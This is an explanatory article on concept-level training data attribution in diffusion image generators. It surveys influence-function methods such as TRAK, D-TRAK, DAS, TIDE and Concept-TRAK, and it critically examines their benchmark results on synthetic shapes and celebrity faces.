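# Concept-level data attribution: finding the training images behind a style, object or feature in image generators

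## How is a generated image traced back to training data?

Concept-level data attribution estimates which training images enabled an image generator to produce a particular thing, such as a character, an object or a drawing style. It is a branch of training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. The narrower task exists because image generators combine what they learn. A generator can draw a cartoon character in pencil without being trained on any such drawing, if some of its training images showed the character and others were pencil sketches. The company that owns the character will want to find the pictures of the character, while an illustrator who wants credit will care about the sketches.

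Attribution concerns whether a training image helped cause the model's ability to draw the character, meaning that a model trained without that image would draw the character less well. This is easy to confuse with whether the image contains the character or resembles the generated picture. An image can contain the character and look just like the output but have made almost no difference, for instance because the training set held a thousand others like it.

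Most research so far has dealt with whole-image attribution, which traces one complete generated picture. The concept-level methods reuse nearly all of its machinery.

### Diffusion models

Almost all of this work concerns diffusion models, the family of generators that includes Stable Diffusion. At the centre of a diffusion model is a neural network that predicts noise. During training, the software takes a training image $x_0$, picks a random timestep $t$ (usually a whole number from 1 to 1,000) and mixes the image with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

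$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so at a low timestep the image is barely speckled and at a high one almost nothing of it remains. The network receives the noisy image and the timestep and outputs a prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the noise, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's adjustable parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error:

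$$\mathcal{L}(x_0;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often 50 times, removing some of the predicted noise at each step.

A text-to-image model also receives a caption $c$, and its prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)$ (leaving out $t$ for brevity). The same network can make a prediction with no caption, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$. Classifier-free guidance, the usual way of making pictures follow their captions closely, runs the network both ways at every step and exaggerates the difference:

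$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + w\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\,]$$

Setting $w=1$ gives the ordinary captioned prediction, and Stable Diffusion users commonly choose a value around 7.5. The difference in square brackets is the guidance vector, which gives the direction in which the caption shifts the prediction. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) later built a concept-level method on this vector in *Concept-TRAK*.

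### Leave-one-out and the influence score

The cleanest definition of a training image's contribution is the change in a number, called the utility $V$, when the model is retrained from scratch without that image. This is called leave-one-out retraining. For a whole picture $\hat{x}$, a common choice of utility is the model's loss on $\hat{x}$. If the loss rises when training image $x_i$ is removed, then $x_i$ helped the model produce $\hat{x}$.

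Nobody can measure each training image's effect at scale by retraining the model without it. For MS-COCO, a collection of about 118,000 captioned photographs that researchers use as a mid-sized test bed, this would take about 118,000 training runs. Training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and this variation can easily hide the effect of one photograph.

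Statisticians have a shortcut, the influence function, which replaces retraining with calculus. Instead of deleting $x_i$ outright, suppose its weight in the training loss falls by a small amount $\delta$. Before the change, the parameters sit at a minimum of the total training loss, where the pulls of all the training images cancel out. Afterwards $x_i$ pulls a little less, and the parameters slide to a new minimum nearby. To first order they move by

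$$\Delta\theta \approx \delta\,H^{-1}g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta)$$

and the utility changes by the product of this movement with its own gradient, $g_V = \nabla_\theta V$. Dropping the constant $\delta$ leaves the influence score:

$$\mathcal{I}(x_i, V) = g_V^\top\, H^{-1}\, g_i$$

The training gradient $g_i$ measures how strongly the training image pulls on each parameter, and the query gradient $g_V$ measures how sensitive the utility is to each parameter. The inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, converts the image's pull into a change in the parameters. Removing one image hardly shifts a parameter where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the training set holds it in place, but can shift it a lot where the loss is nearly flat.

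Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and a training image has gradient $g_i=(1,1)$. That training image scores 0.01 for a generated image that depends only on the first parameter, and 1 for one that depends only on the second. Without the Hessian, both scores would be 1.

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum and that the loss near it is shaped like a bowl. Large neural networks satisfy neither condition very well. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) tested influence functions on ordinary image and language classifiers and found that the scores predicted the results of retraining poorly. The size of the matrices is also an obstacle. A small diffusion model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 thumbnail photographs, has 35.7 million parameters. Its Hessian would have more than $10^{15}$ entries, and storing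 one gradient for each training image would take about 7 terabytes.

### TRAK and random projection

TRAK, short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", makes the calculation practical. Park and colleagues treat the trained network as if it were linear in its parameters near their final values, so that each example matters only through its gradient. They then multiply every gradient by the same random matrix $P$, which reduces its $d$ numbers (one per parameter) to a much smaller number, $k$. Each of the $k$ new numbers is a random weighted sum of all the old ones. The influence score uses gradients only through their inner products, and a 1984 result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that random projection approximately preserves those with high probability.

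Write $\phi(x) = P^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ for the compressed gradient of the model's output $f$, and stack the compressed gradients of all the training images into a matrix $\Phi$. The score becomes

$$\phi(\hat{x})^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i)\; r_i$$

The small $k \times k$ matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian, and $r_i$ measures how badly the model still fits the training example. With $k = 32{,}768$, a common setting, the 7 terabytes of CIFAR-10 gradients shrink to under 7 gigabytes. Park and colleagues also average the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data, which reduces the effect of randomness in individual training runs. On classifiers, TRAK matched methods that need thousands of retrained models, using less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

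However, too much compression may leave TRAK unable to separate influential images from irrelevant ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. A training example's influence on itself, which ought to be large, shrinks in proportion to $k/d$, while the bound on scores between unrelated examples shrinks only with the square root of $k/d$. Making the projection a hundred times smaller therefore reduces self-influence about a hundredfold but the bound only tenfold.

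### Why the diffusion loss is a poor guide

Moving TRAK from classifiers to diffusion models exposed a different problem, in the loss itself. For one random draw of noise and timestep, the gradient of the diffusion loss is

$$2\,(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)^\top\,\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$$

A trained network already predicts the noise as well as it can, so the difference left in the brackets is mostly the part of the noise it could not predict. That part changes with every draw, so gradients for the same image vary a lot. A reliable estimate therefore averages many gradients, each of which requires another backward pass through the network.

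Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) found a remedy by chance in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*. Their method, D-TRAK, leaves the trained model unchanged but computes the gradients from a different function, the squared size of the prediction, $\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2$. The gradient is then $2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$, which is the expression above without the random $\epsilon$ in the brackets. They measured the benefit with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a rank correlation between the effects predicted from attribution scores and the effects in models retrained on random subsets. On generated images from a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the ordinary loss reached 5.1% with 10 timesteps and 15.5% with 1,000, while the squared prediction reached 16.2% with only 10.

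This result is odd because the size of a prediction does not measure how well the model does anything. Zheng and colleagues say they have no satisfactory theory for it. In an experiment that makes it even odder, they built a family of functions that weight the prediction and the true noise differently, with the ordinary loss in the middle. The ordinary loss did worst, and moving away from it in either direction helped.

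*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation. The loss measures how far a model's prediction is from the true noise, so two models can have the same loss but make different predictions. Lin and colleagues imagine a model trained on cats and dogs that generates a cat. If it is retrained without the cat photographs, the same starting noise will yield a dog, yet the loss may hardly change. They tested the idea by removing 1,000 random images from a small training set and regenerating 60 pictures. The change in each picture correlated at 0.26 with the change in loss and at 0.49 with the change in the noise predictions.

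Their Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) therefore estimates the distance between the two models' predictions directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t,t) - \epsilon_{\theta_{\setminus i}}(\hat{x}_t,t)\|^2$$

Here $\theta_{\setminus i}$ denotes the parameters after training without $x_i$. As in TRAK, a linear approximation turns the difference in predictions into a difference in parameters, and a single Newton step estimates $\theta_{\setminus i}$ from gradients, so no retraining is needed. The result is a squared distance, so it measures the size of a training image's effect but not whether the image contributed positively or negatively to the generated picture.

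On generated CIFAR-10 images with 100 timesteps, Lin and colleagues report an LDS of 10.3% for TRAK, 16.1% for D-TRAK and 23.7% for DAS. On a set of 12,500 paintings in five styles, the scores were 19.5%, 23.9% and 32.8%. Ranking training images by visual similarity, using the image encoder CLIP, scored only 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and 6.6% on the paintings, which is good evidence that resemblance and influence differ. A perfect method would score 100%, so even DAS recovers only a modest part of the influence measured by retraining.

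### Unlearning the picture

The main alternative to comparing gradients is to make the model forget images. One could make it forget each training image in turn and check the effect on the generated picture, but that needs a separate procedure for every training image. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) instead make the model forget the generated picture, once, and then look for the training images that it has forgotten along with it.

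Simply pushing up the loss on the generated picture would wreck the model, which would forget everything else too. Wang and colleagues restrain the push with the Fisher information matrix $F$, an approximation to the curvature of the training loss, so that the parameters move mainly where the rest of the training data does not object:

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\hat{x};\theta)$$

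In this update, $N$ is the number of training images and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A training image's score is the rise in its loss, $\mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta') - \mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta)$. To first order, that rise is proportional to $g_i^\top F^{-1} g_{\hat{x}}$, which is the influence score with $F$ in place of $H$. In practice, the method measures the training image's loss under the altered model directly, instead of extrapolating from a gradient as an influence function would. It also doesn't need to store or compress training gradients.

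Without the restraint, removing the 500 top-ranked images and retraining did no more damage to the generated picture than removing 500 at random. The restrained method did slightly better than D-TRAK when measured by the loss on the generated picture, although removing D-TRAK's top-ranked images changed the pixels more. The method is slow because each new query requires measuring the loss on the whole training set again, which takes over two hours on MS-COCO.

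### Attribution as a search

Text-to-image services charge around 5 to 10 cents for a picture, so spending hours of computation to explain one is impractical. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, move the heavy computation to a single preparatory stage. They generated 5,000 pictures and, for each, used an improved version of the unlearning method to rank the 10,000 most similar training images by influence. They then trained a small network to imitate the rankings. The network takes features from two existing encoders, DINO for the image and CLIP for the caption, and turns them into a vector, or embedding. Training images with high influence on a picture have embeddings close to that picture's embedding. Attribution then becomes a nearest-neighbour search, as in an image search engine.

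The table gives their measurements on MS-COCO. The last two columns show how much the loss on the generated picture rose, in thousandths, after retraining without the top-ranked images; higher is better.

| Method | Time per picture | Storage | Top 500 removed | Top 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| TRAK | 3.76 min | 290 GB | 5.18 | 7.05 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
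| Unlearning (improved) | 2.28 h | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |
| DINO and CLIP text, untuned | 18.6 ms | 578 MB | 4.88 | 8.02 |
| DINO and CLIP text, tuned | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 |

Generating a picture took 21.5 seconds on the same hardware. D-TRAK takes longer than that to trace the picture to its training data, while the tuned embedding adds almost no time. The tuned embedding keeps most of the accuracy of the unlearning method it imitates. But the untuned encoders, which use no information about the model under study, achieve a good part of that accuracy, and at 4,000 images they beat TRAK.

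Wang and colleagues also applied the embedding to Stable Diffusion and LAION-400M, a training set of 400 million captioned web images. They could not retrain a model at that size, so they could only check that the embedding reproduced the unlearning method's rankings, and only among 100,000 candidates that a CLIP search had selected for each picture. If the unlearning method's rankings are wrong, reproducing them is little evidence of which images influenced the picture. They may be wrong, since embeddings built from image features alone did much worse in this test than those that included text. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the unlearning scores were following the captions. The embedding also learns only the order of the training images, so its results don't show whether a picture has a few dominant sources or thousands of weak ones.

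The most recent work, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, September 2026), starts from a better gradient method and then distils it. It defines influence much as DAS does, by how far the model's output at noisy versions of the generated picture would shift if a training image were missing, but the definition also covers newer kinds of diffusion model. The resulting method, TID, avoids random projection by approximating the curvature one network layer at a time. It also adds the same noise, at the same strength, to the generated picture and every training image before comparing gradients, so that differences in the noise are not mistaken for differences between the images.

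Liu and colleagues tested TID by removing the top-ranked images, retraining, and regenerating the pictures from the same starting noise. Diffusion models retrained after random removals produce nearly the same picture from the same noise, so a visible change suggests that the removed images mattered. They score the result from 0.5, meaning no better than random removal, to 1, meaning always distinguishable from it. TID scored 0.835 on CIFAR-10. The score fell to 0.758 when each image got its own independent noise, and to 0.757 when the gradients came from the ordinary diffusion loss, which fits what Zheng and colleagues found three years earlier.

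TID still has to recompute gradients for the whole training set for every query. Its distilled version, TIDE, condenses the diffusion model's internal activations into a vector of 768 numbers. Preparing TIDE took between 3.8 and 10 hours on one H100 processor, depending on the dataset, compared with 12 to 38 hours for DAS. After that, TIDE attributes a picture in milliseconds, with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation than TID. It scored 0.858 on CIFAR-10 (DAS scored 0.762), 0.850 on a set of about 50,000 paintings (DAS 0.804) and 0.748 on MS-COCO (DAS 0.733).

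These results are good for the computation required, with two reservations. Liu and colleagues removed the top 2% of images for 20 pictures at once, so the retrained models had lost roughly 30% of their data. This test can show that the top-ranked images matter as a group, but it is too coarse to show that the first-ranked image mattered more than the fiftieth. On MS-COCO, the only one of the three datasets with captions, plain DINO similarity scored 0.731. TIDE's lead over it is smaller than the standard error of either score, though TID, which scored 0.783, has a more convincing lead.

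Speed is no longer the main obstacle, at least on datasets of this size. All these methods take a complete picture and return one ranking of the training images. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they were attributing the whole image, and left attribution of its style, structure and individual parts to later work. In the influence formula, this limitation comes from the query gradient $g_V$. When $V$ is the loss on a pencil drawing of a cartoon character, the gradient mixes the character with the pencil strokes and the blank paper behind them, so the ranking cannot separate the images that taught the model the character from those that taught it the strokes or the background.

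## What does it mean for training images to drive a concept?

Tracing a single concept requires a utility $V$ that depends on that concept and as little as possible on the rest of the image. Park and colleagues use expected concept presence, which is the estimated probability that an image contains the concept, averaged over the images a model generates.

$$V_c(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\,[\,p(c\mid x)\,]$$

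Here $x\sim p_\theta$ means that the model with parameters $\theta$ generated image $x$, and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ contains concept $c$. Under this definition, a training image drives the concept to the extent that the average would fall if the model were retrained without it. If the average for "dog" drops from 0.90 to 0.88 after retraining without a set of photographs, that set contributed 0.02. An image that only helps the model draw glossier fur contributes nothing unless the fur makes the dogs easier to recognise.

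For common concepts, removing one image at a time may tell us very little. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) finds that three text-to-image models start to imitate a face or an artist's style once the training set contains between 200 and 600 images of it, depending on the model and on whether the subject is a face or a style. If a training set holds 5,000 works by one painter, removing any single work would presumably leave the imitation intact. Each work would then score close to zero, even though together they enable the model to imitate the painter. The threshold avoids this problem by counting the images that contain the concept, but it treats them as interchangeable and so cannot rank them.

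*Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2025) uses "concept attribution" to mean finding the model parameters that produce a concept, rather than the training images behind it.

### Everything the model draws, or one picture

Expected concept presence depends on which pictures are averaged. For global attribution, Park and colleagues start each picture from fresh random noise. In one test on generated faces, they requested eyeglasses in 256 pictures and let the other attributes vary at random. So in practice the utility measures how reliably the model produces eyeglasses on request, not how often they appear without being requested.

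Local attribution starts from the noise that produced the picture in question. The sampler used here is deterministic, so the average covers only that one picture. A retrained model would turn the same noise into a somewhat different picture, and the utility measures how much of the concept remains in it.

In their example, a global query for "dog" returns training photographs of many breeds, because the model learned what dogs look like from all of them. A local query about the dog in one generated picture, which looks like a bulldog, returns mostly bulldogs. Similarly, a local query about a generated sports car returns sports cars, and one about the chair in a picture of an "avocado chair" returns chairs with rounded shapes.

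Whether local or global attribution is appropriate depends on its purpose. If a company complains that a generated advertisement shows its character, the dispute calls for local attribution because it is about where the character in that advertisement came from. Images from which the model learned other versions of the character are irrelevant. A developer who wants to remove unsafe material from a training set needs global attribution, because the concern is every picture the model might produce. Crediting artists for a style that the model has learned is also a global question, although paying them a share of each picture sold would require a local score for every sale.

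### Prompts with and without the concept

The formula doesn't specify how to determine whether a picture contains the concept. The most convenient way is to use the image generator itself. Park and colleagues compare the generator's noise predictions under two prompts, such as "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". By Bayes' rule, the difference between the predictions points towards images for which the model assigns a higher probability to the extra words, "of Pikachu". The pencil style largely cancels out because it is in both prompts.

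Prompts can express anything that captions describe, including styles and relations between people, but they work poorly for things without a name. Defining a concept with a prompt also makes the definition depend on what the model associates with the words. If the model has learned a word wrongly, attribution will find the training images behind that wrong meaning.

The concept being traced depends on how the prompts are worded. An earlier version of the Concept-TRAK paper isolates "old" by comparing "old woman" with "young woman". This captures ageing in women, so it would be little use for finding the images from which the model learned about old houses. Comparing "old woman" with plain "woman" would give a third concept, because the women the model typically generates already look a certain age.

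Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, replace the concept with a fixed alternative and leave the rest of the condition unchanged. To study colour, they can compare a red triangle with a blue one. This holds shape constant, but it measures red relative to blue, which may differ from red relative to no stated colour.

The Concept-TRAK case studies show how much depends on these choices. Park and colleagues ran global attribution on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that included the following pairs:

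| Concept | Prompt with the concept | Prompt for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mario | "character, Mario" | "character" |
| Nudity | "person, nude, naked" | "person" |
| Violence | "zombie, bloody, violence, gore, horror, grotesque, skull, fear, death, creature" | (empty) |
| Distorted hands | "hands, distorted hands, amputated fingers" | "realistic hands, five fingers, 8k hyper realistic hands" |
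| Hug | "people hug each other" | "people" |

They chose Mario to illustrate copyright claims, and nudity and violence to illustrate cleaning up training data. They chose hands to trace a well-known fault of image generators, and hugging to see how a model learns relations. The results are qualitative, consisting of the top-ranked images for each concept. They had no known sources to compare these images with and did not retrain the model to check whether the images mattered.

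The Mario and hug prompts change little besides the concept. The violence prompt, with its zombies and skulls, comes closer to describing horror art, and a news photograph of a street fight would have little in common with it. The hands prompts mix anatomy with picture quality, since the comparison prompt asks for "8k" realism as well as five fingers. A blurry photograph of a normal hand might therefore rank higher than it should. The paper also swaps the two hands prompts to look for the images that taught the model to draw hands well.

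Wording may also explain a failure they report. When they compared "character, Simpsons" with "character", some of the top-ranked images showed other cartoon characters. They suspect errors in estimating the gradients. But the word "character" does not specify a cartoon, so the difference between the two prompts includes the general look of cartoons, and images of other cartoons may be reasonable results. Using "cartoon character" as the comparison would be an easy test.

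### Other ways to say what the concept is

A separately trained classifier avoids the problem of wording. Park and colleagues give the example of one that detects whether a person is wearing glasses. Developers can train a classifier for any property that people can label consistently, even if captions rarely mention it. But the concept then becomes whatever the classifier responds to. If most of the people with glasses in its training photographs were old, it may also respond to wrinkles, and some of the credit will go to photographs of old people. Concept-TRAK applies the classifier to the model's estimate of the final image, which is very blurry early in generation, so a detail as fine as a thin metal frame can register only in the later steps.

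Some qualities are easier to recognise than to label. For these, Park and colleagues derive a version based on pairs of images, of which people preferred one, $x^+$, and rejected the other, $x^-$. It assumes that every image has a hidden score $r$ and that people choose $x^+$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(x^-)\big)$$

where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Pairs like these could capture "looks natural" or "well composed". Every consistent difference between the two groups becomes part of the concept, though, so if people happened to prefer the brighter images, brightness counts too. To avoid training a new model on the preferences, the derivation also replaces the hidden score with squared distances to the preferred and rejected images themselves. With only a few pairs, this may describe those particular images better than the quality that people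 liked in them.

One can also look for the concept inside the network. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) uses linear probes to do this for image classifiers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one hidden layer, and it represents the concept as a direction in the space of those activations. The concept doesn't need an everyday name. One concept in the paper is the transition between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as pomegranate seeds on a flat background.

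A weakness of probes is that the same labelled examples can define different concepts depending on which layer the probe uses. When Konz and colleagues traced "snake", the top-ranked images for deeper layers showed whole snakes, while those for an early layer showed textures common on snakes. When they limited probes to a few of the activations in a layer, almost all the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images had a honeycomb pattern resembling snake scales. The labels alone don't specify which of these concepts is meant, so someone looking for the sources of "snake" would have to choose.

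*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It represents a concept by either a probe or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features. People choose a probe's concept in advance, but they have to interpret an autoencoder's features after training, and the concept they care about may be missing or spread over several of them.

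Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, extend this to models that process images and text together. They train the autoencoder so that each feature matches a phrase and covers a compact region of the image. On one set of questions about images, this reduced the share of the image on which a feature was active from 0.688 to 0.120. However, they attribute a particular prediction, rather than a concept, to training examples, and use the features to explain how each example affected that prediction.

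A learned token suits a particular thing the model has no word for, such as one family's cat. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, taught generators new concepts by tuning them on exemplars, which are one or a few images of each concept. Park and colleagues adapted this by freezing the model and learning only a new token, $\langle V\rangle$, that makes the model produce the thing in the exemplars. They can then compare "a tattoo of $\langle V\rangle$ snake" with "a tattoo of snake". The token also absorbs anything else the exemplars have in common, such as the sofa the cat always sits on. Because the rest of the model is frozen, the token can only represent something the model could already draw.

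The earlier version of Concept-TRAK proposed learning such a token from a generated picture as a route to local attribution, which narrows the concept from "dog" to "this dog". Reusing the starting noise instead narrows the set of pictures and keeps the concept as "dog". For a picture of a bulldog, the first approach looks for the training images from which the model learned to draw this kind of dog, and the second looks for those that led it to draw a dog there at all. A photograph of a poodle could matter for the second but not the first.

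Finally, people can point at the concept instead of describing it. In *Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a detector that takes an object in a generated picture and locates the regions of training images that contributed to it. This is useful when someone cares only about the bench in a picture of a Japanese tea room, for example. According to the paper's supplement, the method is limited to objects. A style usually covers the whole canvas, so drawing a box on the picture cannot separate the style from the subject. A box around two people hugging also includes their faces and clothes.

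### Containing, resembling and causing

All these definitions are meant to identify causes. But looking at the top images in a ranking shows only whether they contain the concept or resemble the output. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that the images that cause an output, those that contain the concept and those that resemble the output can be different. They trained a generator on small photographs of animals and plants, after deliberately relabelling some of the animals as "plant", and then traced pictures the model generated under the "plant" label.

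Suppose one of the relabelled photographs shows a trout and the model has generated a rose. The photograph contains no plant and looks nothing like the rose, but it still helped teach the model what to draw for the label "plant". Without it, the model would produce slightly fewer animals for that label.

Whether the trout drives the concept "plant" depends on how the concept is defined. If "plant" means whatever the model draws under that label, the trout contributes positively. It contributes negatively if "plant" means what an independent classifier labels as a plant, because training on the trout makes real plants rarer in the model's output. Someone looking for labelling errors could use either definition, as long as they knew whether to look for positive or negative contributions.

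The mislabelled animals were much harder to trace than the plants. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, CADT, which compares the model's internal responses to the concept in the generated picture and in each training image. Its first-ranked image was correct 97% of the time when the sources were genuine plants, but 38% of the time when they were relabelled animals. For D-TRAK, a whole-image method, the figures were 87% and 41%. An image counted as correct if it came from the right group, so even perfect accuracy would not prove that a particular training image had influenced a particular picture. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that CADT's score does not measure the effect of retraining without an image.

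Kowal and colleagues offer a reason why rankings tend to favour resemblance. A query based on a single example includes all of its surface features, so training examples that share them score highly. They cite earlier work on language models in which plain word matching rivalled or beat influence-based methods at finding the sources of facts. Replacing the example with a concept should reduce this problem, though a local query partly reintroduces it by relying on a single picture. In the bulldog illustration, the photographs returned contain a dog, resemble the output and may well have caused it, so we can't tell from the result which of the three the method was detecting.

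## Why does attributing the whole image fail for a single concept?

A two-parameter model shows how ranking training images by their influence on the whole picture can mislead someone who cares about one thing in it. Suppose the first parameter controls drawing style and the second controls the object. Suppose also that the Hessian is the identity matrix, so an influence score is the inner product of two gradients.

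The model has generated a pencil drawing of Pikachu, the Pokémon character, and the query gradient is (3, 1). The style number is larger because the pencil strokes affect the whole canvas. The training set includes a pencil drawing of a dog, with gradient (2, 0), and a photograph of a Pikachu doll, with gradient (0, 2). Their scores are

$$(3,1)\cdot(2,0)=6, \qquad (3,1)\cdot(0,2)=2$$

so the dog ranks well above the doll. If the query keeps only its object part, (0, 1), the scores become 0 and 2, and the order reverses. The dog's score of 6 is right for the picture as a whole, since the dog drawing did help the model learn to draw in pencil. It only misleads someone who wants to know where Pikachu came from. Park and colleagues open their paper with a real case of this kind, in which the images that TRAK ranks highest for a pencil-drawn Pikachu are pencil drawings of other things.

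A realistic Hessian would change the scores but not solve the problem. If the loss has curvature $h_s$ in the style direction and $h_o$ in the object direction, the scores become $6/h_s$ and $2/h_o$, and the doll's is higher whenever $h_s$ is more than three times $h_o$. The curvature depends on the model and its training data, not on which concept the user is asking about, so style should dominate in some models and the object in others.

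### Red triangles

Testing this requires a generated picture whose concepts come from different training images. Park and colleagues made 10,000 small images, each showing a red or blue triangle or circle at a random position, but held out every red triangle, so the model saw red shapes and triangles, but never a red triangle. They trained a diffusion model that receives colour and shape as separate inputs until 99% of its attempts at red triangles satisfied a pair of classifiers. Training the model part of the time without its inputs, as developers usually do to enable classifier-free guidance, badly damaged its ability to combine colour and shape.

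They then traced generated pictures back to training images and measured precision@10, the share of the ten highest-ranked training images that are correct. A training image is correct for shape if its shape matches the generated picture's, and correct for colour if its colour matches. Concept-TRAK, which contrasts the model's predictions with and without a concept, ranks the training images separately for shape and for colour. The other methods produce a single ranking, which Park and colleagues scored once for shape and once for colour.

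| Method | Shape, seen combinations | Colour, seen combinations | Shape, red triangles | Colour, red triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TRAK | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Random ranking | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last row is a calculation that assumes the three remaining combinations are equally common. A third of the training images are then red, so a random ranking would score about 0.33 on colour. DAS and D-TRAK did worse than chance, scoring zero, because they consistently put shape first and every image in their top ten was a blue triangle.

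The comparison in the table is uneven because no single ranking could have done well on red triangles. In the training set, blue triangles match only the shape, red circles match only the colour, and blue circles match neither. Since no training image matches both, the two scores of a single ranking can't add up to more than 1.00, and their average can't exceed 0.50. DAS and D-TRAK reached that limit, so a more accurate estimate of whole-image influence would not have raised their average. Concept-TRAK could return red circles for the colour question and blue triangles for the shape question. Its average of 0.85 does show that its rankings change with the concept, which the whole-image methods' rankings can't do.

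TRAK's results are harder to interpret because some of its errors may be noise. On seen combinations, its shape score of 0.67 is only a little above chance. Park and colleagues computed the gradients for the whole-image methods from ten noisy versions of each training image, and Zheng and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that ten timesteps were far too few for the ordinary diffusion loss that TRAK uses.

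Precision in this test measures only whether a training image contains the concept. Someone could score 1.00 by looking up "red" in the training labels, without examining the model. The test may also penalise images that helped. If the training set had contained only blue triangles and red circles, colour and shape would always have changed together, and the model could not have learned which input controlled colour and which controlled shape. The blue circles in the actual training set break that link, so removing them might well leave the model unable to draw a red triangle, yet they count as wrong for both shape and colour.

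### Smiling men with glasses

The second test uses CelebA-HQ, 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Park and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and chose three attributes: eyeglasses, male and smiling. They removed every picture of a smiling man with glasses and trained a model to generate faces with any requested combination of the three. They stopped training when the model produced the missing combination 95% of the time, again as judged by classifiers.

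Precision is hard to interpret here without knowing how common each attribute is. A random ranking's expected precision equals the attribute's prevalence, the share of candidate images that contain it. Park and colleagues say in an appendix that many attributes, such as eyeglasses, appear in more than half of CelebA-HQ. For eyeglasses, that is about ten times too high. One GitHub user, in a question to the developers of an image-editing system, reported 1,377 faces with glasses and 25,622 without, or about 5% with glasses. The developers replied that the labels came from CelebA, the larger collection from which CelebA-HQ was made. The total of about 27,000 images fits CelebA-HQ much better than CelebA. In CelebA itself, 6.5% of faces have eyeglasses, according to *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations.

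*UVCGAN v2* (2023) reports about 11,000 men and 19,000 women in CelebA-HQ, so about 37% are male. The smiling share is the least certain of the three, because the available figure, 48.0% from *SwordBench*, describes the parent collection. Removing the smiling men with glasses lowers all three shares slightly. If men and women with glasses smile as often as everyone else, about 3% of the remaining faces have glasses, 35% are male and 47% are smiling.

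The table sets these chance levels beside the published scores for pictures of smiling men with glasses.

| Method | Eyeglasses | Male | Smiling | Average | Average on seen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| DAS | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| TRAK | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| D-TRAK | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Random ranking (approximate) | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

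Chance is much higher on seen combinations because most of those pictures show someone without glasses. For these pictures, any training image without glasses counts as correct, and 97% of the training faces have no glasses, so a randomly ranked image is almost always correct.

D-TRAK's published average fell from 0.50 to 0.30 on the held-out combination because chance fell, and D-TRAK was close to chance both times. DAS did far better than chance in both cases, and seven of its top ten images had glasses, whereas ten random images would probably have had none.

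The format also limited DAS here, as it did with the red triangles. With smiling men in glasses removed, no training face has more than two of the three attributes, so the three scores of a single ranking can add up to at most 2.00 and average at most 0.67. DAS reached that maximum with scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.70, so every image in its top ten must have shared two attributes with the generated face. Its fall from 0.96 to 0.67 was unavoidable. Still, someone who wanted the sources of the glasses would get three faces without glasses in every ten, with nothing in the ranking to mark which ones to ignore.

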